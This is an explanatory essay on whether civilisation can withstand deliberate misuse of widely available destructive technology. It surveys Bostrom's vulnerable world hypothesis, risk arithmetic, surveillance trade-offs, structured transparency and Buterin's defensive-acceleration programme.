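# Whether a civilisation can withstand the misuse of widely available powerful technology, and what antifragility would require

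## What it means to withstand misuse

Since 1945, few groups have had the means to kill millions of people in an afternoon. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no private group thought ever to have had one. Other technologies may spread much further. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) considers a world in which biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end technical civilisation, which very few people have had so far. A society in that world might carry on much as before, or survive only by changing how it polices people and shares knowledge. More hopefully, attacks could leave it stronger.

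Misuse here means the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define AI misuse the same way and exclude accidents and incompetence, though they acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as harm. Releasing a virus from a laboratory on purpose is misuse, but its accidental escape through a torn glove is not. Both might kill the same number of people, but an attacker looks for the weakest point in the defences.

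A burglary at a small shop can illustrate four ways the victim of an attack may fare. If the shutter withstands the burglar's crowbar and the shop opens as usual the next morning, the shop is *robust*: it takes the shock without changing. If he empties the till, but the insurer pays and the owner is trading again within a week, the shop is *resilient*. Suppose instead that he steals forty pounds through a back door nobody had thought about. The owner bricks up the door, and over the next ten years she loses less to thieves than she would have if he had never come. The shop has gained from the burglary and is in that respect *antifragile*, the writer Nassim Taleb's term for whatever gains from shocks, within limits. If the burglar burns the building down and the owner, who has no insurance, never trades again, that is *ruin*, a loss from which there is no recovery. No later gain can offset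 it, and the owner can't use anything she learned from the attack.

Resilience is the loosest of these terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts resilience measures into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Against a biological attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA would help a society resist, contact tracing and quarantine would help it absorb the shock, stockpiled vaccines would help it recover, and stronger international rules on biosecurity would be an adaptation. Robustness in the shop's sense falls mostly within the first function. A place's resilience also depends on the disaster. *No Place to Hide*, a study of which regions would best come through nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other global disasters, found none that is resilient to all of them. Australia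 did well across the widest range, but even it would need continued trade. The features that help most often (isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government, decentralisation) frequently conflict with one another.

Whether a society can withstand misuse also depends on how bad an outcome one has in mind. Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Sotos is concerned with the end of technical civilisation, and other authors with human extinction. An estimate of the probability of one of these outcomes can't be used for another. Devastation by Bostrom's measure need not be ruin, since a world that had lost 15 per cent of its people might well rebuild.

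### The chain of factors

The danger from a widely available technology depends on how many people have access to it, what share of them are willing to attack, what share of those people go unstopped, and what share of the remaining attempts succeed. It also depends on how much damage each successful attack does and how fast society recovers. The values below are invented to show how the first four factors combine. How many people would really attack is a disputed empirical question.

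| Factor | Illustrative value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 100 million | 100 million people |
| Share willing to attack in a given year | 1 in 10 million | 10 would-be attackers a year |
| Share whom nobody stops | one half | 5 attempts a year |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2 per cent | 0.1 successes a year |

A rate of 0.1 successes a year averages one per decade, but a particular decade may have none. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). With λ = 0.1 and T = 10, the chance is 63 per cent. Halving any one of the four factors, whether the number of people with access or the share of attempts that succeed, lowers λ to 0.05 and the chance to 39 per cent.

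Sotos reaches the same result with only two parameters, in a model he built to estimate how long civilisations capable of sending signals into space tend to last. E is the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. With E at 100 million and P at one in a billion, his formula also gives a 63 per cent chance that civilisation ends within ten years. His P combines willingness, evasion and success (one in ten million, times a half, times a fiftieth). If nine governments each had the same P, it would take about 110 million years, on average, for one of them to end civilisation; with 100 million individuals, it would take ten. Governments have far greater means and much more to lose than individuals picked at random, so this comparison shows only the effect of the number of actors.

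Halving one factor once barely lowers the risk over a century. At 0.05 successes a year, the chance of at least one in a hundred years is still above 99 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, the rate has to fall a thousandfold from its original 0.1 a year, which takes about ten halvings. They could all come from one factor or from several, and much of the disagreement over policy is about where they could be found.

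The harm from a successful attack also depends on damage and recovery, which that calculation leaves out. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they produce one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, most cities would probably escape destruction even if there were several such teams. If they produce a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, one team is enough to cause that many deaths. Recovery matters because the next attack may arrive before society has repaired the damage from the last, and a society that could withstand each attack alone may not withstand them in close succession. At 0.1 successes a year, the chance of another successful attack during recovery is 18 per cent if recovery takes two years and 86 per cent if it takes twenty.

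Risk analysts already use a chain of this kind for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, in which experts estimate ranges for the inputs, since nobody knows them exactly, and analysts run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The cyber model reports its result as expected economic damage per year. An average is useful for fraud or ransomware, because the losses are frequent and the victims mostly stay in business, but it is a poor guide to the risk of ruin. A society that loses 1 per cent of its wealth every year has the same expected loss in the first year as one that runs a 1 per cent chance every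 year of losing all of it, although only the second could be ruined in that year.

### When attackers are not independent

The 63 per cent figure rests on the assumption, which Sotos states openly for his own model, that each actor behaves independently of the others. Real attackers learn about other attacks from the news, and Bostrom observes that once somebody has carried out a new kind of attack, the idea occurs to people everywhere. Suppose that each attempt, successful or not, inspires half an attempt more on average, and that those inspire others at the same rate. The total number of attempts then doubles, and the ten-year chance of a success rises from 63 to about 86 per cent. If each attempt inspires one or more further attempts on average, the total keeps growing until something else stops it. If only successful attacks inspire imitation, the chance of a first success does not change,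 but the number of successes that follow it grows.

Coordination can concentrate the same number of successful attacks into fewer, worse episodes. If the same average of 0.1 successes a year comes in batches of ten, because a group plans them together or because one leaked method works everywhere at once, the chance of any success in a decade falls to about 10 per cent. Most decades are then quiet, but a bad one brings ten attacks at once, with no time to recover between them or learn from the first before the second. A long peaceful record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if attackers acted alone.

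The share of people willing to attack may also change as access widens. One in ten million is an average over the people who have the technology now, and the next people to get it may be different. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that disturbed, unskilled individuals might gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. If so, lack of skill has been holding back some of the people most inclined to attack, and doubling access could more than double the number of attackers. Amodei also cites evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so some people evidently already have both the skill and the wish to kill, which would make the effect smaller.

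Sotos also leaves near misses out of his model. In the worked example, about forty-nine of every fifty attempts fail, and a society that studied those failures might lower its later risk. A society can gain from attacks only if it has such failures to study before an attack succeeds.

### Three layers of defence

The chain follows the attacker's steps, while *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence that would all have to fail before a threat killed everyone. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting. *Response* keeps one that has started from becoming global. *Resilience*, used here in a narrower sense than above, is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover in the long run. Access, willingness and interception all belong to prevention. The damage an attack does depends largely on response,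 and recovery on resilience.

One example is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Because the release is malicious, preventing it means combating extremism or keeping dangerous information and materials out of reach. The virus starts small and spreads by itself, so responders have time they would not have with an asteroid, and an early response does far more good than a late one. To kill everyone, the virus would also have to reach people in shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples, which it could do only if someone carried it to them.

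The probability of extinction, p, is the product of three probabilities:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it gets past response *if it has got past prevention*, and e the chance that it gets past resilience if it has got past both. Halving any of them halves p, as with the factors in the chain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a planner should ask which of the three she can halve the most times for a given sum, not which she can lower by the most percentage points. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and little can lower it, so the money should go to deflection and food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out, so a large budget is best spread over all three. A small budget may be spent before the cheap improvements in one layer are used up.

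The words "given that" make the probabilities conditional, and multiplying conditional probabilities is always correct. Multiplying the layers' overall failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose each of the three layers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, a threat gets through all three one time in a thousand. Now suppose the failures have a common cause, a great war, which is under way 5 per cent of the time. Each layer fails nine times in ten during wartime and just under 6 per cent of the time otherwise. Each still fails one time in ten overall, but all three fail together in 3.7 per cent of cases, thirty-seven times as often as the simple product suggests, and nearly all of those cases fall in wartime.

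Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out interactions between layers, but they give an example of one disaster disabling the defence against another. In 1977 a terrorist attack closed an airport, and the diverted aircraft crowded a second one so badly that planes had to use the same route for taxiing and take-off. Two of them collided on the runway, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Defences can also interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions that slow an epidemic may also slow research into a treatment.

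The assumption that defences fail independently is hardest to believe when the threat is deliberate misuse. An attacker who has evaded the police is probably more capable than most, and so more likely to have planned for the response. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that someone who wants to leave no survivors can anticipate the survivors' plans.

### Where the main views would intervene

Four views of how to respond differ mainly in the factor they try to change. Those who think only near-total prevention is enough, a position associated with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, want to cut the share of attackers who go unstopped, through policing that catches almost all of them in time. Those who would build defences first want to reduce the share of attempts that succeed and the damage each success does. Sotos models this as a fall in E, because people whose weapon no longer works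 drop out of the count. Those who would limit access want to reduce the number of people who can use the technology, through measures such as the identity checks that Anderljung and Hazell discuss, and accept that these will also turn away some people with honest purposes. Those who trust ordinary institutions to adapt rely on smaller losses and faster recovery, though Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence so far on how well resilience measures work against harms from AI.

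## The case that only near-total prevention is enough

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck because technology policy has not been especially careful or wise. Nobody can return a ball to the urn, so humanity's strategy so far has been to hope that the urn contains no black ball.

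In the simple version of the image, the colour of every ball is a surprise. He later adds that researchers often have some clue to what they will find, that some inventions must come before others, and that many people are reaching into the urn at once, so an inventor who refuses to draw a ball can usually only delay its discovery.

### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, but Szilard could not have known that then. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

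Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and everyone he told could tell others. Suppose he and Einstein then persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The dismissed physicists would wonder what the ban was for, and some would work it out. If a hundred did, and each had only a 5 per cent chance of telling somebody (both numbers are invented), the chance that they all kept quiet would be 0.6 per cent. Even if they all did, physicists abroad would make the discovery themselves.

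The government could also restrict the materials by seizing batteries and stopping glass production, but no civilisation can give up metal, and old glass would remain available for a long time. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, people abandon others, and the state executes anyone it catches with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, societies split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. Any civilisation that later recovered would face the same danger once it relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

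As far as anyone knows, no such shortcut to a nuclear explosion exists. But the bomb stayed out of most people's reach because of physics, which no government controls.

### The hypothesis

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this case. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilisational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of its *semi-anarchic default condition*. Bostrom defines this condition by three features. First, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, there is no reliable mechanism for solving global problems when states' vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely.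 Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

His threshold for devastation is 15 per cent of the world's population, more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He sets it far below extinction because he wants to know what danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Somebody who distrusts surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

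He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation need not be doomed, because the hypothesis concerns what happens by default. A vulnerability can also be temporary. The one in the thought experiment would end if some later technology made it affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, but it would be permanent if no such protection were possible.

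Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation with it. The easier the technology is to use, the less damage each use has to do. One person with a home-made hydrogen bomb can't devastate civilisation, because building hundreds of bombs and moving them undetected to hundreds of cities would still be a formidable task. But hundreds of people acting independently could each destroy one city. With the pathogen described earlier, one small team could devastate civilisation alone. Bostrom expects attackers because human character is so varied that some small fraction of people will do almost anything, out of ideology, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. A later section examines evidence on the size of that fraction.

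His other types do not depend on wide access to a weapon. In a "safe first strike", a few powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon before their rivals do. In a "worse global warming", many people each gain a little from doing something that is devastating when they all do it. In "surprising strangelets", responsible people cause a disaster by accident, for instance by running a physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter.

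### Four ways to make a vulnerable world safe

In principle humanity could restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom finds little promise in the first two.

He thinks it is unrealistic to expect people everywhere to stop inventing things, and that the permanent stagnation that would follow if they did would itself be an existential catastrophe. He finds it more sensible to halt or slow particular lines of work. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, which could make uranium enrichment use less energy and be easier to hide, but would make nuclear power only slightly cheaper. He also favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones (the subject of the next section), but he does not think this can deal with a weapon that keeps its advantage over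 every defence.

Changing people's motives could help when few of them have the weapon. At first, only specialists in one kind of laboratory may be able to use a new biological technique, and closer screening of job applicants could then lower the risk for several years. In a conflict between two superpowers, a more peaceable attitude in either government could help a great deal. Once a weapon is available to everyone, Bostrom thinks even a very successful effort to change motives would achieve little. He suggests that if half of the apocalyptic residual gave up the wish to destroy, the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent.

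### Why half as many attackers would not mean half the risk

The figure differs from the result in the chain of factors described earlier, where halving the number of willing attackers halved the rate of successful attacks, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with an unknown technology. Bostrom supposes that, if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, it is roughly as likely to let that person kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. With a world population of eight billion, devastation by his measure means 1.2 billion deaths. If no two attackers kill the same people, the number of successful attacks needed is as follows.

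| Deaths per successful attack | Successful attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

If 2,000 people attacked and all of them succeeded, they would devastate civilisation in every row. Halving their number to 1,000 would prevent this only in the top row. Reducing 100 attackers to 50 would not change the outcome in any row. Halving the number of attackers helps only when the number needed to devastate civilisation lies between the old number and the new one.

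Bostrom gives the idea without the derivation, but a short calculation reproduces his figures. Let R be the number of people who would attack, and let the number needed be equally likely to fall in any power of ten between one and some ceiling above R. If that range spans k powers of ten, the chance that R attackers are enough is

log₁₀R ÷ k

Halving R subtracts log₁₀2, or about 0.30, from the top of this fraction, so the risk falls by a proportion of 0.30 ÷ log₁₀R, whatever the value of k. That is 10 per cent if there are a thousand willing attackers and 5 per cent if there are a million. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the residual that no punishment can deter. One in a million of today's population is 8,000 people, and halving that number would reduce the risk by 7.7 per cent.

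This result depends heavily on treating each power of ten as equally likely. If every *number* between one and 10,000 were equally likely to be the number needed, most of the probability would lie in the thousands, and halving the attackers would halve the risk. Bostrom's assumption is a common way to express ignorance about scale, and he says only that it is arguably right. He also counts only first-order effects. A slightly kinder population might cooperate better on other remedies, and fewer attackers might mean a longer wait for the first attack.

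The same arithmetic explains why he asks so much of the police. If they stopped 99% of 8,000 willing attackers, 80 would remain and, on these assumptions, the risk would fall by only about half. If they stopped 99.9%, eight would remain and the risk would fall by about three quarters. Where a single success is enough, they would have to stop all 8,000. Deterrence would not stop them all, because some would act even if they were certain to be caught. Limits on information or materials fail if the secret is easy to rediscover or the ingredients are as common as glass.

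### What the policing would involve

States would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" may question the wearer over the audio link or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both software and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian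 names to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system.

He estimates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about US$140, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent of world GDP after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries and slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. He assumes the $140 figure and does not break it down into equipment, computing and staff. At that price he expects the system to save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

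Jailing innocent people could be a more serious drawback than the price of the equipment. Bostrom expects that, after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among eight billion people, that ratio would allow the system to jail up to 800,000 innocent people, or one in 10,000. A system that wrongly jailed one in a hundred would jail 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom mentions milder versions, in which people under weak suspicion lose access to the necessary equipment, or only people on a list wear the tags. These would spare most of the population, but they depend on knowing in advance whom to watch.

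Policing within states would not be enough if one state refused to take part. A pathogen released from a country without surveillance could kill people everywhere, so Bostrom would want a global authority able to make every state comply. He notes that, for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, this authority would not need to be legitimate, and one superpower dominant enough to impose its will would be sufficient. He doubts that voluntary agreement would come in time. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible and spent well over ten trillion dollars on the weapons, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He acknowledges the Montreal Protocol, which dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer, as a counterexample.

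Waiting for a specific danger before building the system could leave too little time, because a discovery might be misused within days or even hours and the system would take many years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He accepts that this would create a "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who gained control of the system could use.

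### The danger from the authority itself

A government able to watch everyone and overrule every state could also devastate civilisation, and states have come closer to doing so than any private group. Some estimates put the deaths from the Mongol conquests at more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years. States did much of their worst killing inside their own borders, and everyone would live inside the borders of a world government.

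Its incentives would be poor even if its founders meant well. It would have to stay in power to prevent private attacks for centuries, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and hold back any invention that might enrich a rival, even if the invention was harmless. It would also want the most advanced weapons and AI for itself. And a government that can solve a problem may not choose to. Many governments could tax fossil fuels, for example, but subsidise them instead.

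Bostrom concedes much of this. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional because everything they say is on the record. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a harmful ideology captured it, it might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way. He considers the possibility that rulers would kill much of their own population once robots can replace the workers and an AI police force can suppress revolt, though he thinks the wealth from automation would often weaken their motive.

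He answers that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in panic after an attack, and that the project might be worth doing even if it raised the risk of totalitarianism. Whether it is worth doing depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If the chance of devastation in the next century were 10 per cent without the system and 1 per cent with it, the system would reduce the risk by nine percentage points. But if the authority had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a catastrophe itself, that would add up to 9.5 per cent over the century and cancel the gain.

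The two catastrophes may also differ in how long they last. A world that lost 15 per cent of its people could probably recover, whereas a tyranny with total surveillance and no foreign rivals might be permanent, and so count as ruin. But some black balls could cause extinction. Bostrom does not attempt the overall comparison. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed with others. His practical suggestions are much more modest, and begin with closer oversight of biotechnology.

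### Whether the world is friendly

Near-total prevention would be unnecessary if no black ball exists. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the more hopeful possibility the *friendly world hypothesis*. Roughly, the hypothesis is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He deliberately does not define it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, because he wants a position that is interesting in itself, with a continuum of views between the two. Both hypotheses could be true, since a weapon that was sure to kill a fifth of humanity but could never end civilisation would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's threshold and leave it friendly by Nielsen's.

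Nielsen writes that he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life but has come to doubt it. The usual evidence for one is that science has done far more good than harm, but that record has limited bearing on more powerful tools, because even medium-scale destruction was very difficult for most of history. A subtler argument is that if ordinary water could turn into a form that froze every ocean it touched, this would surely have happened by chance over billions of years, and nobody would be here. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules have arisen by chance, but somebody who understands the physics can search where the dangerous ones are likely to be.

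He also describes a planet where nobody could recognise the danger without learning enough chemistry. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires. Its sand is magnesium with a thin coating of oxide. Given a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium would ignite and burn hot enough to split the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could sweep across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. Nuclear weapons are a real example of such a hidden danger. Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons officer who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

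No ordinary test could settle which hypothesis is true, because the hypotheses concern all possible future technologies, and how dangerous a technology is depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire is less dangerous in a city with hydrants and building codes, and a virus is less dangerous to people whose immune systems recognise it. So even the invention of a devastating weapon would not prove that devastation had been nearly inevitable.

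Nielsen's examples are good reasons not to assume a friendly world, but they do not establish how probable it is that the world is vulnerable. That probability matters because, according to Bostrom, the case for stronger policing and governance grows roughly in proportion to it. Someone who puts it at 90 per cent has about twice as strong a reason to give up freedom for protection as someone who puts it at 45 per cent, even though both can deny being confident that the world is not vulnerable.

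### Monitoring that reveals only specified dangers

People might lose less freedom if monitors learned only about the dangers they were looking for. In a talk on surveillance, Garfinkel (2018) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag sees everything in it, whereas a perfectly accurate dog would reveal only whether it contained a bomb. The bag's owner could also see that the dog was used and hear whether it barked.

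Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe the general aim of making information available for approved uses but not for others. They credit Eric Drexler with the name *structured transparency*. Three obstacles make this aim hard to reach by ordinary means. First, anyone who receives a copy of the information can use it for anything. Second, proving one fact often means revealing others, as when someone shows a doorman her driver's licence to prove her age and also reveals her address. Third, an overseer brought in to prevent abuse also knows everything and could abuse it.

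Cryptography can partly remove these obstacles, because it allows people to compute an answer from data that none of them can see in full. Suppose three companies want to know their combined losses without disclosing their individual losses. Each company splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two companies. It then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The three published sums add up to the combined losses, and no company has revealed its own figure.

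More elaborate methods of this kind, called secure multiparty computation, can search for suspects. Garfinkel gives the example of a robber who has held up several banks. Police have traditionally collected the records of every mobile phone near each bank, which can cover tens of thousands of people, and looked for a number that recurs. A protocol published in 2014 would give them only the names that appear on all the lists. Another protocol finds mismatches between companies' tax records without collecting the records, and Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used it. He also cites Joshua Kroll's work on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency could use them to prove that it was following an approved procedure while keeping the details secret from people who might evade it.

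Trask and colleagues add tools for the other parts of the problem. Each tool guarantees something narrow. Digital signatures can show where data came from. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can infer about one person from a published result. Dividing control over the data among several parties can prevent any one of them from changing its use alone.

| Tool | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
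|---|---|---|
| Private search across lists | Which names meet a fixed rule, with no other names disclosed | Whether those people are guilty, or who is missing from the lists |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That an agency followed a particular procedure | Whether the procedure is wise, or whether the agency runs another one in secret |
| Signed data | That a record came from a certain source and nobody has altered it | Whether the source recorded what mattered |
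| Differential privacy | That a published result reveals little about any one person | Which individual is dangerous |
| Divided control | That enough of the parties consented to a use | Whether they are honest or colluding |

Differential privacy is therefore of little use for finding a single attacker, though it may protect patients well in a study of an epidemic. The other tools could narrow a search considerably, but they all need somebody to specify the danger first, which makes them a poor fit for Bostrom's problem. A dog trained on known explosives will ignore a new one, and a search written last year would probably miss a battery wired to metal between sheets of glass. After a new discovery, somebody would have to rewrite the rule within days, while the parties who share control might reasonably want weeks to examine the change. Publishing the new rule could also teach people how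 to make the weapon. An agency could keep the rule secret and prove that it had been approved, but the public would then have to trust whoever approved it.

*Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) extends structured transparency from policing to relations between states. At home, overseers would have only agreed kinds of access to information, under permissions that others could revoke. Abroad, a state could give verifiable assurances about its military capabilities, or its compliance with an arms-control treaty, without revealing everything else about its forces. The difficulties include the amount of computation required, the reliability of the systems and the need to establish trust. Some of these are practical and may shrink. A more basic limit is that proofs about declared facilities can't rule out hidden ones, so physical inspection and intelligence would still be necessary.

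Nielsen has the most ambitious aim. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provably" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google, Microsoft and the American National Security Agency hold far more information about people than the East German Stasi did, yet seem to have done individuals much less harm. Most surveillance has also had little outside oversight, so obvious improvements remain untried. But he has no design yet, so there is nothing to verify. The companies' record is also weak evidence, because they do not run the police and courts of a world government.

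Bostrom is hopeful about structured transparency and thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to surveillance that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse. But he warns that the finished system may not match its designers' good intentions, that flaws may appear only after a period of normal use, and that others might copy a well-guarded system without its safeguards. Trask and colleagues also concede that a malevolent operator could protect everyone's data perfectly and still use the results to manipulate people. The tools would lower the cost of surveillance and make some abuses harder, but they can't ensure that those in charge remain willing to be bound by them.

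### The premise that carries the argument

Bostrom's argument requires near-perfect policing because a few successful attacks might be enough to cause devastation. How many it would take depends on society's defences as well as on the weapon. If police stopped 99 per cent of the 8,000 would-be attackers in the earlier example, 80 would remain, and in the worst case all of them would succeed. If each attack killed a billion people, two would be enough. If protective measures held the toll to a million per attack, devastation would take 1,200 attacks. The 80 attackers would then kill 80 million people, a toll on the scale of the Second World War, but 1 per cent of humanity and well short of the threshold.

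Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. His case for near-total prevention therefore rests on the premise that adequate protection against some widely available weapon will never exist or will come too late. He thinks there may be no adequate defence against nuclear weapons, but they are not widely available. He does not estimate how likely it is that a future technology will be both widely available and without an adequate defence.

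## The case for building defences first

Even where a defence against a dangerous technology is possible, much depends on whether it arrives before the weapon. In 2002 Bostrom proposed *differential technology development*, the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that the protection comes first. Twenty years later Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford set the principle out more fully, distinguishing technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it. The second group includes defensive technologies, which protect people from others' use of dangerous ones. In their classification, a cheap machine for building viruses increases risk, while an air filter that catches any virus is defensive.

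### Why the order matters

Building defences first doesn't require anyone to give up an invention for good. Rob Wiblin made this point in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), his interview with the programmer and co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He said that almost everyone in the debate wants inventions A, B and C eventually, but they disagree about whether A has to come before B because A makes B safe.

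Suppose a weapon becomes widely available in 2040 and a complete defence in 2050. If successful attacks occur at the rate used earlier, 0.1 a year, until the defence arrives, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The chance falls to 18 per cent if the defence comes in 2042, and to zero if it comes in 2039. In all three cases, the world has both inventions by 2050. Delaying the weapon by eight years would reduce the chance of an attack as much as bringing the defence forward by eight years.

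Speeding up all research equally shortens the dangerous gap between the arrival of a weapon and the defence against it. If the weapon is twenty years away and the defence thirty, doubling the pace brings them to ten and fifteen years. The gap shrinks from ten years to five, and the chance of a successful attack within it falls to 39 per cent. Halving the pace would postpone the danger but stretch the gap to twenty years and raise the chance to 86 per cent. Someone who fears the gap therefore has a reason to dislike a general slowdown, but a stronger reason to favour developing the defence first.

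The argument so far assumes a complete defence. An incomplete one leaves some risk each year, and even a small yearly risk adds up over a century, so building it early mostly gives people time to develop the next defence.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) points out that civilisation has often caused a problem with one generation of technology and fixed it with the next. London's air was dirtier in the late nineteenth century than in the Great Smog of 1952 but is now far cleaner, and the ozone layer is recovering. In his view, both improvements depended on people organising treaties, research and public money. But smog and ozone loss also left a functioning society with decades to respond. A pathogen that can kill billions from one release might not, so a defence would have to exist before the release.

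### Defence without a central authority

Buterin adds the political condition that the defences should not give more power to a central authority. He calls his programme *d/acc*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for several things, chiefly defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

Buterin's first argument for the condition comes from geography. Switzerland has kept an unusually decentralised government through centuries of dangerous neighbours, partly because mountains make it hard to invade. The highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, stayed independent of the surrounding states for similar reasons. On the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy, people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin wants technology to give everyone the kind of protection that mountains gave the Swiss. He chose these cases as illustrations, and they fall well short of testing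 the idea. He also grants that where central government is distant, local strongmen may be free to steal and oppress.

The second argument is that a central authority may itself be the source of the danger. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responds to Bostrom's freedom tag, a wearable surveillance device, by pointing to Covid-19. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures provoked a political backlash that may last for decades. He is just as critical of people who would spread technology widely without caring whether it favours attack. He thinks this would create a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and then never giving up power. He also thinks that slowing down all technology fails because whoever cheats gets ahead, although he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

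### The four areas

Buterin divides defence into four areas. The first is large-scale physical defence, where he rates resilient infrastructure above missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so local food and solar power could save many people even if no warheads were intercepted. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion, as a model.

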